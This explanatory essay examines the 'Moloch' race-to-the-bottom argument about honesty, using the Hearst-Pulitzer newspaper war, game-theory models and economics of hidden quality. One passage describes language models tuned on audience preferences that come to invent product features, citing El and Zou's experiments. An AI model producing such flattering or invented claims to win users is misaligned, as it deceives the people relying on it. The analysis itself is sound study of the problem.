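# Competition and honesty in AI-mediated information: the "Moloch" argument and its game theory

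## The argument and the terms it uses

Newspapers, advertisers, politicians and the makers of chatbots all compete for an audience. Some writers argue that this competition can make all of them less honest, even when none of them wants that result. The usual name for this pattern is "Moloch", or a multipolar trap. Each actor responds sensibly to its rivals, but together they produce an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have reached by cooperating. The argument is older than artificial intelligence (AI), and a newspaper war of the 1890s illustrates most of its parts.

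In 1895 William Randolph Hearst bought the *New York Journal* and set out to overtake Joseph Pulitzer's *World*. Pulitzer's newsroom motto was "Accuracy! Terseness! Accuracy!", but he lowered his standards once Hearst arrived, according to the State Historical Society of Missouri's *Joseph Pulitzer*. Hearst filled the *Journal* with scandal, crime and pictures. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Hearst-Pulitzer Circulation War*, the *Journal*'s circulation rose so fast that Pulitzer cut the price of his morning paper to one cent, but the *Journal* still passed the *World* by the end of 1897.

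On February 15, 1898, the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing 266 of the crew. Nobody has ever established the cause. Two days later Pulitzer's *World* ran the headline "Maine Explosion Caused by Bomb or Torpedo?" The same day, Hearst's evening edition announced that government divers had discovered the torpedo hole. The Library of Congress' *The Spanish American War and the Yellow Press* (2024) recounts that newspapers misreported evidence and in some cases fabricated it. By late March Hearst's headline was "Spain Guilty!" Pulitzer could have printed only the little that anyone knew and risked losing readers to Hearst. Instead he joined in, and both men called for war. Papers in Chicago, Boston and San Francisco took up the same methods. EBSCO judges that they "had no choice" unless they were willing to let less scrupulous competitors drive them out of business.

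In the general form of the argument, several actors compete for one audience. One of them wins over some of that audience by bending the truth a little. The others lose ground until they do the same, which cancels the advantage. Everyone ends up with roughly their original share of the audience, but their content is less honest. This is a race to the bottom, a competitive process in which each actor gives up some shared value, here honesty, to keep up with rivals, so that the value falls for all.

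### Alexander's essay

Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children. The poet Allen Ginsberg gave the name to the monster in the second part of "Howl", published in 1956. *Moloch's bargain*, a Language Log post on the history of the term, counts 39 uses of the name there. The blogger Scott Alexander took the name from Ginsberg for his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (July 30, 2014), in which he reads the poem as an answer to the question of who perpetuates the current system if everyone hates it.

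Alexander replies that nobody has to. He describes a country with two rules. The first requires every citizen to spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks. The second requires citizens to unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen, including the leaders, hates the arrangement, but it lasts because anyone who stops alone is killed.

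That example is deliberately artificial, but Alexander follows it with many more realistic ones that share a mechanism. Competitors for one thing get a chance to do better by sacrificing some other value. Those who take the chance prosper and those who refuse it die out, until everyone's relative position is about what it was and the sacrificed value is gone. Countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on weapons that mostly sit unused, because a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion. Rats on an island full of food spend their spare time making art until the population reaches the limit of what the island can feed. Then a sect that gives up art to forage outbreeds the rest, and after some generations no rat makes art. This can happen without any individual rat changing its behavior, because the artists leave fewer descendants. A market can lose its honest firms in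 the same way.

The numerical example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each produces waste that lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profit. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, every owner earns $700. If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the farm's own waste, a gain of $299 whatever the other owners do. So they all switch off their filters and earn nothing. A pact to use filters does not help by itself, since each signatory can still gain $299 by breaking it.

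The owners end up in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. When all thousand farms have their filters off, an owner who switched back on alone would go from earning nothing to losing $299. Every owner is richer when all the filters are on, but that situation is not a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can be good or bad. *Moloch*, an encyclopedia entry by Ruby and Ravid on the AI Alignment Forum, defines the phenomenon as "a bad Nash equilibrium". Its example is scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with one another and end up with no more grant money than before.

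Unlike some contests, the lake has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. While fewer than 300 farms have switched off their filters, those farms earn more than the $700 they made when every farm ran its filter. They earn less than that only once more than 300 have switched off.

Alexander names four restraints that let good things survive even if such traps are everywhere. Where resources are plentiful, actors can keep values that do not help them compete. Physical limits stop some races early; for example, a slave owner who withheld food and sleep would soon get less work. Firms and politicians also win partly by giving customers and voters what they want, which Alexander calls utility maximization. Finally, people coordinate to penalize cheating through laws, guilds, professional codes or social disapproval.

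Customers impose the restraint that matters most for honesty, and Alexander's example of its weakness could serve as a model of the whole problem. Coffee growers cannot let quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying. But if the growers find a pesticide that raises yields and makes drinkers ill, and the drinkers do not know about it, competition favours using the pesticide even though it harms customers. Competition favours false claims in the same way when readers cannot check them.

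Alexander expects technology to weaken the restraints. He applies this to speech, writing that as knowledge of psychology and public relations grows, "the power of truthiness relative to truth increases". The essay offers no measurements to support this, and it predates the AI systems that now write for the public. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes the essay's general pessimism, arguing that people are not wholly selfish and mostly deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than its examples suggest.

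### Honesty and quality

Much of what Hearst and Pulitzer printed was trash but not dishonest. Hearst's Sunday edition ran comics, sports, crime and "lonely hearts" columns. A reader might think less of a paper for running these, but a comic strip doesn't deceive anyone, as the torpedo hole story did.

Content shows degraded honesty, as the term is used here, when it states falsehoods, invents details, exaggerates, or misleads by selection or flattery. Low quality alone does not count. Outright invention is the clearest case, but exaggeration is more common. The *Indianapolis Journal*, in a passage reprinted by the Library of Congress, described how to take a single line, true or merely rumoured, and pump in "the carbonic acid gas of imagination" until the story is three columns long. Selection can mislead without a false sentence, as when a seller lists a product's virtues and leaves out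 the fault that would have stopped the sale. Flattery misleads people about themselves or about how good their ideas are.

The definition depends on the content, not the speaker's state of mind. This makes it easier to apply to AI, because people disagree about whether a program can intend to deceive, but anyone with the product description can check whether an advertisement matches it. The definition also excludes some things that people dislike for other reasons, such as a speech that is inflammatory but accurate. The Stanford researchers Batu El and James Zou were therefore right to measure populist campaign rhetoric separately from disinformation in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), their experiments on AI named after Alexander's Moloch.

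### The four premises

With honesty defined, the argument comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

1. The reward premise: at the margin, less honest content wins more of the audience than honest content.
2. The pressure premise: actors who stay honest lose enough that they follow the others, or less scrupulous actors replace them.
3. The shared-loss premise: once all have followed, the gains cancel, and every competitor is worse off than if all had stayed honest.
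4. The no-remedy premise: reputation, law, platform rules and agreements do not stop the process.

Therefore competition lowers the honesty of the whole supply of information, against the wishes of the people who produce it, and keeps it low.

"At the margin" means for a small change from the current content. A slight exaggeration may attract readers whom a wild lie would repel. The reward premise is false if audiences desert a source that shades the truth, or if shading makes no difference to them. Testing it requires comparing a straight version and an inflated version of the same thing, with everything else equal. The *Journal*'s success doesn't provide that comparison. Hearst also had $7.5 million from the sale of his father's mining stock, spent freely on the best journalists in the city, and had the most popular comic strip, so we can't tell how many of his readers came for the fabrications.

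Even if dishonesty brings an advantage, the pressure premise can fail. An honest outlet that loses a twentieth of its readers may be able to carry on, and some readers may seek it out because its rivals have grown unreliable. The *New York Times* adopted "All the News That's Fit to Print" in February 1897, a year before the *Maine* sank, and marketed itself as the sober alternative. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Biography of Joseph Pulitzer* describes him as "drawn into" the fight with Hearst, which fits the premise, but he withdrew from yellow journalism after the four-month Spanish-American War, and the *World* survived to expose a Panama Canal scandal in 1909. The rivalry also doesn't fully explain Pulitzer's sensationalism, since Hearst had learned it from the *World*, and in the early reporting from Cuba Pulitzer's correspondents were better than Hearst's at finding atrocity stories or making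 them up.

The shared-loss premise is about losses to the competitors, not to the public. Readers in 1898 were plainly worse off for believing in the torpedo hole, but it is much less clear that the two publishers were. Both papers passed a million in circulation, and in November 1898 the *World*'s business manager compared their revenues in a memo that was good news for Pulitzer, according to Columbia University Libraries' *Joseph Pulitzer and The World*. If sensational falsehood enlarges the total audience, all the competitors may gain while only the public loses. That would be a serious harm but not a trap. Competitors in a trap should welcome a rule that binds them all, whereas competitors who are profiting will fight it.

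The no-remedy premise is the easiest of the four to refute, because a single working remedy disproves it. Readers did eventually come to mistrust the yellow papers, and some publishers responded by advertising their reporting as unbiased. But this did not happen until the early 1900s, after the war was over. A remedy can exist but come too late to prevent the damage, so its speed matters too.

The Moloch argument is about people who would rather be honest but feel that they would lose to competitors if they were. It depends on falsehoods that win customers. The claims that some people lie for money and that AI systems make mistakes are weaker, and easy to confuse with it. A swindler would lie even without competitors, and competition gives a company reason to fix mistakes that annoy customers. A list of frauds or chatbot blunders, however long, is therefore not evidence for the argument.

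### Where AI comes in

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to produce whole articles or conversations. Its developers first adjust billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous collection of existing writing. This makes the output fluent, but not yet useful to a customer.

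So developers usually add a further stage, in which they tune the model on people's preferences. The model writes two versions of, say, an advertisement. Someone picks the better one, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make text like the winner more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model's writing moves towards whatever the pickers like. The pickers may be paid raters or ordinary users; El and Zou used other language models playing the part of customers. Unless the pickers check facts or the developer adds a separate test for truth, the procedure reinforces a pitch that won by inventing a feature just as it reinforces one that won by being clear. A company that tunes a model on sales can therefore end up with invented features that nobody there decided on, whereas an editor in 1898 had to decide to print the torpedo hole.

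An AI-mediated information environment is one in which AI writes the content, ranks it, or answers the audience directly. When AI writes the content, the competitors are still sellers, candidates and publishers, but their writer is cheaper and easier to adjust. Ranking systems choose which videos or posts each user of a platform sees. Many of them do this by predicting engagement, meaning measurable responses such as clicks, viewing time or shares, so people who make videos and posts need a program to rank their work highly before it can reach a human audience. When AI answers directly, a chatbot replies to the user's question, and the companies that make chatbots compete to keep users coming back. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened usually gets a single account, whereas a New Yorker in 1898 could buy both papers and see that one presented a torpedo attack as fact and the other as a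 question.

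## Four different games that are called a race to the bottom

"Race to the bottom" describes at least four situations that look similar from outside. In each, content becomes less honest and most of the competitors regret it. But the causes differ, so the remedies do too. A public pledge of honesty can end one of these races but is useless in another. An example with two news outlets shows how they differ.

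Suppose the outlets cover the same city for the same readers, and each chooses whether to report honestly or exaggerate in each edition. Their payoffs measure whatever their owners care about, which is mostly money but may include pride in the work. If both are honest, each gets 5. If only one exaggerates, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both exaggerate, each gets 3. The first number in each cell of the table is A's payoff.

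| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A exaggerates** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

### The prisoner's dilemma

Exaggerating raises outlet A's earnings from 5 to 7 if outlet B is honest, and from 2 to 3 if B exaggerates. A does better by exaggerating whatever B does, so game theorists say that exaggerating dominates honesty. B faces the same payoffs, so both exaggerate and earn 3 each, although each would earn 5 if both were honest.

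This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor separately offers two prisoners their freedom in return for testimony. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so learning more about B doesn't help A. Promises don't help either, because A gains 2 by breaking a promise that B keeps. The fish farmers' pact didn't help for the same reason.

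The prospect of another edition does help keep outlets honest. Suppose each outlet stays honest until the other exaggerates, then exaggerates in every later edition. John Nash described this policy of permanent retaliation in the early 1950s, in comments on a report about one of the first experiments with the game. An outlet that cheats earns 7 instead of 5 in that edition, then 3 instead of 5 in every later one.

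Whether that is worth it depends on how much the future counts. Let *d* be the weight an outlet puts on the next edition relative to the current one. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next edition at all. Steady honesty is worth 5 + 5*d* + 5*d*² and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 7 now and 3 in every later edition, or 7 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good when

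5/(1 − *d*) ≥ 7 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ (7 − 5)/(7 − 3) = 1/2.

If there is always a 50% chance of another edition, an outlet can expect one more on average, and the loss from that edition cancels the gain from cheating. A daily paper that expects to be in business for years is far above this 50% threshold.

In practice the threat is weaker because B has to notice the cheating. If B takes *k* editions to find out, A collects the extra 2 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1/2. With a delay of ten editions, *d* has to be at least 0.93. The delay is longest for claims that neither readers nor rivals can easily check.

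Journalists also make honest mistakes, and under permanent retaliation a single mistake can leave both outlets earning 3 forever. Tit for tat, a milder policy, starts with honesty and then copies whatever the rival did last. But an error still sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. Over time, two error-prone outlets that follow the policy average 4.25 an edition, the mean of the four payoffs. Outlets can remedy this by forgiving some exaggerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula by the game theorist Per Molander for the most an outlet can forgive without less forgiving rivals exploiting it. With these payoffs, an outlet should overlook one exaggeration in three.

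A known end date causes a different problem. Two election campaigns can't punish each other for anything said on the final day, so both exaggerate then. Since that will happen anyway, neither has a reason to hold back the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. In experiments, people rarely reason that far back.

Even if the outlets expect to compete for a long time and can detect exaggeration quickly, they may not be honest. Exaggerating in every edition remains an equilibrium, since neither outlet gains by being honest alone. The folk theorem shows that when players care enough about the future, a repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria with any frequency of mutual honesty, from never to always.

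### The stag hunt

A lone exaggerator might earn 4 instead of 7, with the other payoffs unchanged, if readers can compare its story with the honest rival's and see which parts are exaggerated. When both outlets exaggerate, readers have no honest version for comparison, so each outlet still earns 3.

If B is honest, A now does best by being honest too, earning 5 rather than 4. If B exaggerates, A still does best by exaggerating, earning 3 rather than 2. Universal honesty and universal exaggeration are both Nash equilibria, and both outlets prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. An outlet's only reason to exaggerate is the fear that its rival will.

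With these payoffs, A should be honest if it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to be honest. An outlet that looks only at the worst case will exaggerate, because its worst result is then 3 rather than 2. Trust gets harder as the group grows. Suppose there are ten outlets, and a single exaggerator cuts the honest ones' payoff to 2. A then needs at least a 50 percent chance that all nine others will be honest. If it treats their choices as independent, it has to be about 93 percent sure of each.

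A pledge can work in this game, because an editor who believes that the others will keep it has no reason to break it. The difficulty is getting everyone to believe this at the same time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Inadequate Equilibria*, gives the example of the classified-ads site Craigslist and an imaginary better site called Danslist. Everyone would gain if they all moved to Danslist together, but the first buyer to arrive would find no sellers. To move together, people have to trust whoever proposes the move and know that others do too. Academics have managed this a few times. A single editor who resigned from an overpriced journal would only have lost a position, but in these cases the whole editorial board resigned, founded a new journal and brought the field's authors along.

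*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an online essay, argues that most supposed prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts once we count repetition, reputation and contracts. If so, a good equilibrium exists and there is no general pull towards the bad one. The essay adds that there are usually several good equilibria and they suit different people, as when two friends want to meet at a pub but prefer different pubs. News outlets might similarly disagree about what counts as exaggeration. A tabloid might want a code that tolerates loud headlines and forbids anonymous sources, while a paper that relies on leaks might want the reverse. Both would prefer either code to none, but they could still end up with none because they can't agree.

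A reviewer of that essay tried the idea on five textbook prisoner's dilemmas. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race looked more like the pub problem. So did doping in sport, if the question is how to set up an authority to punish it. Marketing remained a prisoner's dilemma, because rival companies are limited in what they may discuss with one another. This is one person's judgment, but marketing is the case closest to competition over content.

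### The commons

When there are many outlets, readers who catch one exaggerating a story may come to trust all of them a little less.

Suppose an outlet that exaggerates gains 2 and does 6 of damage, shared equally among all *n* outlets, including itself. Exaggerating then changes its earnings by 2 − 6/*n*, which is −1 with two outlets, 0 with three, 0.5 with four and 1.94 with a hundred. An individual outlet therefore gains by exaggerating only when *n* is greater than 3. But the group loses at any *n*, because each exaggeration does 6 of damage and brings in only 2. If all the outlets exaggerate, each is 4 worse off than if none had.

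The first outlets to exaggerate gain from it. If *k* of the *n* outlets exaggerate, each exaggerator earns 2 − 6*k*/*n* more than it did when everyone was honest, which is positive as long as fewer than a third of outlets exaggerate. With thirty outlets, nine can exaggerate and all nine will earn more than before. They would therefore oppose a rule against exaggeration at the stage when it would be easiest to introduce.

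In this model, mergers could make the news more honest. A company with at least a third of the market bears at least a third of the damage, which is enough to remove its incentive to exaggerate. The model leaves out the other harms of concentrated press ownership. A fine of 2 for each exaggeration would remove the gain regardless of the number of owners.

The threat of permanent retaliation can deter deliberate exaggeration here as well. If every outlet would respond to one exaggeration by exaggerating forever, giving the next edition a third of the weight of the current one would be enough to deter any single outlet, however large the group. But a mistake would also trigger the retaliation, and larger groups make more mistakes. If a hundred outlets each exaggerate by mistake once in a hundred editions, at least one does so in 63 percent of editions, so honesty would probably collapse within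 the first few.

In this arithmetic, the temptation to exaggerate is the same however many outlets are honest. Garrett Hardin's 1968 example of herdsmen who overgraze a shared pasture is different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temptation to overgraze grows as more herdsmen hold back, because grazing is worth more when the pasture is in good condition. Trust may be similar, since a false story is worth more in a medium that readers believe. If so, a campaign for honest reporting would get harder as more outlets became honest.

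### Selection

In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the commons, somebody decides to be less honest, but a market can also become less honest without anyone making that decision. Suppose some editors never exaggerate, others always do, and none change. Outlets that earn more than the average expand, and those that earn less shrink and eventually close. In the standard version of this model, called the replicator dynamics, each type's share of the market is multiplied every round by its earnings divided by the average.

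This game keeps the original payoffs, pairs outlets at random in each round, and starts with 99 percent of them honest. At first, an honest outlet nearly always meets another honest one and earns 4.97 on average, while an exaggerator earns 6.96. Honest outlets make up less than half of the market after 14 rounds and less than 1 percent after 26. By then, average earnings have fallen from 4.99 to about 3, although no editor has changed how they behave.

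Persuasion fails here because the honest editors already agree, which leaves hardly anyone to persuade. An exaggerator who converts earns less and shrinks, and the remaining exaggerators take over the space. While exaggerators are rare, their share grows by about 40 percent a round, so an appeal that converted half of them would delay their growth by about two rounds. To hold their share steady, a campaigner would have to convert 29 percent of them every round, indefinitely. A lasting remedy has to change which outlets grow, through means such as fines, subsidies, or readers who can tell exaggeration from honest reporting.

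Selection can also favour cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma reproduced according to their scores. In most of the runs they published in 1992, the population ended up defecting permanently. But when the starting mix included a strategy very close to tit for tat, its few survivors recovered after the exploiters ran out of victims, and a more forgiving strategy then took over. In simulations from 1993, with a wider range of strategies and occasional mutants, 90 percent of runs reached steady cooperation. These strategies could respond to an opponent's previous move, but the editors in the example above can't.

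The pressure premise covers both choice and selection, and real markets probably mix the two. An editor who copies whichever rival grew fastest last year produces much the same result as selection, even though no outlet closes and the editor never thinks about the game. Tuning a language model on customers' preferences is also a kind of selection, but among ways of writing instead of among firms.

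### Three hard cases

Some situations that resemble a race to the bottom fit none of these models neatly. Changing one or two entries in the original table shows why.

| | Both honest | Lone exaggerator | Its honest rival | Both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Outlets that don't mind lying | 5 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Audience that prefers the lie | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Audience with divided tastes | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
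| Very large prize | 5 | 12 | 2 | 3 |

An outlet whose owner doesn't mind lying may not be in a trap. The original payoffs could include a discomfort of 2 that editors feel when they exaggerate. In money alone, a lone exaggerator would then earn 9, and two exaggerators would earn 5 each, the same as two honest outlets, because the audience splits as before. An owner who feels no discomfort still does best by exaggerating but loses nothing when everyone does it. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter such an owner, since mutual exaggeration earns as much as mutual honesty. If one owner is shameless and the other scrupulous, the scrupulous one exaggerates too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2, and is the only one who would welcome a rule against exaggerating. The shared-loss premise then holds only for the scrupulous owner. Selection works the same way whether or not owners feel discomfort,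 because growth depends on money.

If the audience prefers the lie, universal exaggeration may attract new readers and give each outlet a payoff of 6. Both owners then prefer it to universal honesty, as Hearst and Pulitzer may have in 1898. Repeated play wouldn't make them honest, since neither has a reason to punish the other for exaggerating.

Audiences seldom agree so completely. If enough readers want the truth for a lone honest outlet to earn 4, each outlet does best by doing the opposite of its rival. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve. The market settles with one honest outlet and one exaggerator, so honest reporting survives, although many readers never see it. The *New York Times* established itself alongside the yellow papers in roughly this way.

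In an election, or a contest for a market that one firm will dominate, the winner can gain more than everyone else loses. If a lone exaggerator earns 12, it gains 7 compared with universal honesty, while its rival loses only 3. Exaggerating still dominates, and both outlets still prefer mutual honesty to mutual exaggeration, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. But universal honesty no longer gives the competitors the highest average payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such games impure. Two outlets that took turns exaggerating would average 7 each. Even without coordination, they would average 5.67 if each were honest at random two thirds of the time. Competitors who meet repeatedly might therefore agree to take turns deceiving the public rather than to be honest. Honesty is also harder to sustain by retaliation, because the weight competitors must place on future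 payoffs rises from 1/2 to 7/9.

### Objections to the general thesis

Alexander's thesis is broader than any of these games. He holds that unrestrained competition eventually destroys every value that competitors can trade for an advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) answers that the world plainly doesn't look like that. Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that most have come out better than the theory suggests. Poisons don't keep getting into the coffee, and most military budgets stay reasonable. Scientists have done bad statistics, but many have worked together to expose it.

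He argues that pessimists treat every contest as if it were perfect competition. In economics, that means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete knowledge and free entry. Together these conditions push the price down to the cost of making one more unit. Sellers then have no profit to spare, so any seller that declines an advantage goes out of business. Most real competitors have some slack. Newspapers have it because their products differ and their readers have habits.

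Slack matters a great deal in the selection model, where an honest outlet that earns 2 and has costs of 1 can stay open for as long as its owner likes. It matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, where the owner can afford to be honest but has to want to be, because exaggerating would still earn more. Mowshowitz's list also shows that many races have stopped, but not what stopped them. If food inspectors keep poison out of coffee, the example is evidence that remedies work, and Alexander had already named coordination as a restraint. Mowshowitz also concedes that his optimism would not hold against artificial general intelligence or another extremely powerful optimizer.

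Another objection is that people aren't wholly selfish. Nintil's reply to Alexander suggests, half in jest, that assuming people are 95 percent selfish would be enough. It would not be enough in the original table. If an outlet gave its rival's earnings 5 percent of the weight it gave its own, it would value honesty beside an honest rival at 5.25 and exaggeration at 7.1. Honesty would come out ahead only if that weight were more than two thirds. Nintil argues more convincingly that people who care even a little about others will build institutions that change the payoffs. The fish farmers could sign a court-enforced contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign. Each would then choose between $700 a month and nothing, so each would sign. Nintil admits that one stubborn owner could still hold out for payment from the other 999. A court can also check whether a filter is running far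 more easily than it can decide whether a headline exaggerates.

Nintil also cites research on whether governments race to the bottom by weakening their rules to attract business. Studies of pollution and of environmental certification found no such race, while one on employment protection found some evidence of it. These findings count against treating the race as inevitable, though we can learn little about honesty from them.

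The last objection is that markets preserve many values because people pay for them. Firms have to satisfy customers, workers and shareholders at once, so they can't sacrifice everything to any single aim. This is true and a good reason to doubt that competition destroys everything, but markets best protect the values that buyers can see. Nintil expects a laboratory, a regulator or the customers themselves to discover the pesticide in Alexander's coffee and sue the growers. A reader who can't tell an honest story from an inflated one has no reason to pay more for the honest one, a problem economists call the market for lemons.

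## Why audiences may fail to reward honesty

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes how bad used cars, or "lemons", can drive good ones off the market. Owners learn over time whether their cars are any good, but buyers can't tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. The owner of a lemon is glad to take that price, but the owner of a good car would rather keep it. The cars on sale are then worse than cars in general, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. Akerlof compared this to Gresham's law that bad money drives out good, though people can usually tell bad money from good.

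The same thing can happen to articles. Suppose accuracy takes paid work, so that an article costs its writer between $0 and $2, with every amount equally common. Readers value each article at one and a half times its cost, so one that cost $2 is worth $3 to them. Every article is therefore worth writing, and if readers could see how accurate each one was, all of them would sell, for an average gain of 50 cents.

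If readers can't tell how accurate an article is, they will pay only what the average article is worth, which is $1.50 at first. Writers whose articles cost more than $1.50 to produce then stop writing. The remaining articles cost 75 cents on average and are worth about $1.13. When the price falls to $1.13, more writers leave, and the average article is worth 84 cents. Each round cuts the price by another 25%, and it never settles above zero. In Akerlof's original version, no cars sell at all, even though someone values each car more than its owner does.

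The total collapse depends on the numbers chosen. If readers valued articles at more than twice their cost, every article would sell. Every article would also sell at the original valuation if each cost at least $1 to report, because the average article would then be worth $2.25 to readers, enough to cover the cost of even the most expensive one. A minimum standard that excludes only the worst articles can therefore keep the best ones on the market.

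Akerlof considered lost trade the main cost of dishonesty. A cheated buyer loses money, but honest sellers and potential buyers also miss out on trades they would have made.

Hidden quality establishes only part of the reward premise, however. The inaccurate articles in this example attract only as many readers as the accurate ones, but they cost less to produce. That is enough to drive out accurate reporting where accuracy is expensive. It doesn't explain exaggeration in product descriptions, because an honest description costs no more to write, so a seller gains from exaggerating only if buyers believe the exaggeration.

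### Reputation, and whether readers want accuracy

Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. So does a warrant, which is money that a seller stakes on a claim and loses if someone successfully challenges it. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the brand next time. Akerlof noticed that American chain restaurants cluster along highways between cities, where few customers are local and hardly anyone knows which diner is good.

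A newspaper's name can help readers in the same way. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In early 2025 about 17,000 of its readers took one of two short quizzes. One group tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28 percent of the answers right, little better than guessing among the four options. The control group was asked where news photographs came from and got 88 percent right.

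The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of news outlets, including the *Süddeutsche* itself. But over the next three days they visited its pages 2.5 percent more often than the control group, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every source less reliable, but a trustworthy source deteriorates more slowly than the others, so its relative value rises even as trust in it falls.

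This is good evidence that an established reputation can become more valuable as faking gets easier. But 94 percent of participants already subscribed to the paper, and on average they rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3. Light readers didn't visit more often. A new outlet with equally accurate reporting has no such reputation.

Reputation also helps only if readers care about accuracy. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2019) found that people did not reduce their demand for an outlet when they came to think it was more likely to make false claims. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, the same economists offered American Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan. Fact-checking made readers think the newsletter was more accurate. But when the stories came from a source on their own side, fact-checking did little to raise demand overall, and it reduced demand among Democrats with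 strong ideological views. In later experiments, reported in *The Demand for News* (2023), Americans turned away from a biased outlet only when its bias went against their own politics.

Some readers don't reward accuracy even when they can see it. This is probably more common in politics than in shopping, because people who buy a car on a false belief end up with the wrong car, while people who are wrong about a relief plan may never be affected by the mistake.

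### Why rivals may not expose a trick

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) show how an honest firm's strategy of telling customers what its competitors are hiding can fail, even when advertising is free and everyone understands the message.

In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which are assumed to cost Hilton nothing. Nobody thinks about the extras when booking, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80 and Hilton breaks even.

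A rival chain called Transparent then charges $100, includes the extras, and warns everyone about Hilton's. A guest who hears the warning can pay $100 at Transparent, or take Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and coming by taxi. If that inconvenience is equivalent to $10, Hilton costs $90 and is still the better deal. Transparent's campaign saves the guest $10 and costs Hilton $20, but brings Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". An educated customer is less profitable to every firm, so no firm wants to educate customers.

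Unaware guests subsidize the rooms of informed ones, so hiding the price of extras works only if enough guests are unaware. If a share *a* of guests are unaware and pay for extras, Hilton earns an average of 20*a* dollars per guest from extras and charges 100 − 20*a* for the room. Informed guests avoid the extras, but the inconvenience is worth $10 to them, so their total cost is 110 − 20*a*. This is less than Transparent's $100 only if *a* is above one half. With 80 percent unaware, the room costs $84, unaware guests pay $104 in total, and an informed guest's cost is $94. With 40 percent unaware, an informed guest's cost at Hilton would be $102, so informed guests would choose Transparent. In general, hotels can keep hiding the price if the unaware share is larger than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, here 10/20.

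Unaware customers are common in some markets. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. Hiding a price can also be lucrative. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an experiment with several million users of the ticket site StubHub. Those who didn't see the fees upfront spent about 21 percent more and were 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase. Since the site and its tickets were the same for both groups, the experiment is close to a direct test of the reward premise. However, buyers did see the full price before they paid, so it tested misleading presentation rather than a false statement.

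The hotel argument also applies to some kinds of content. Imagine a review site that costs $5 a month per reader to run and earns $5 a month from each reader who trusts its paid recommendations. If everyone trusts them, the site can be free, while an honest competitor has to charge $5. A reader who learns about the payments can keep reading the free site and check its recommendations elsewhere, which might take $1 worth of effort. Similarly, a New Yorker who saw through the torpedo story could still buy Hearst's *Journal* for the comics.

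### When exposing the trick pays

The curse of debiasing disappears if informed customers can't get the low price without the hidden cost. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) analyzes unavoidable charges in markets where the visible price can't fall below some floor. Free websites are a natural example, since their price is already zero and few could afford to pay people to read them.

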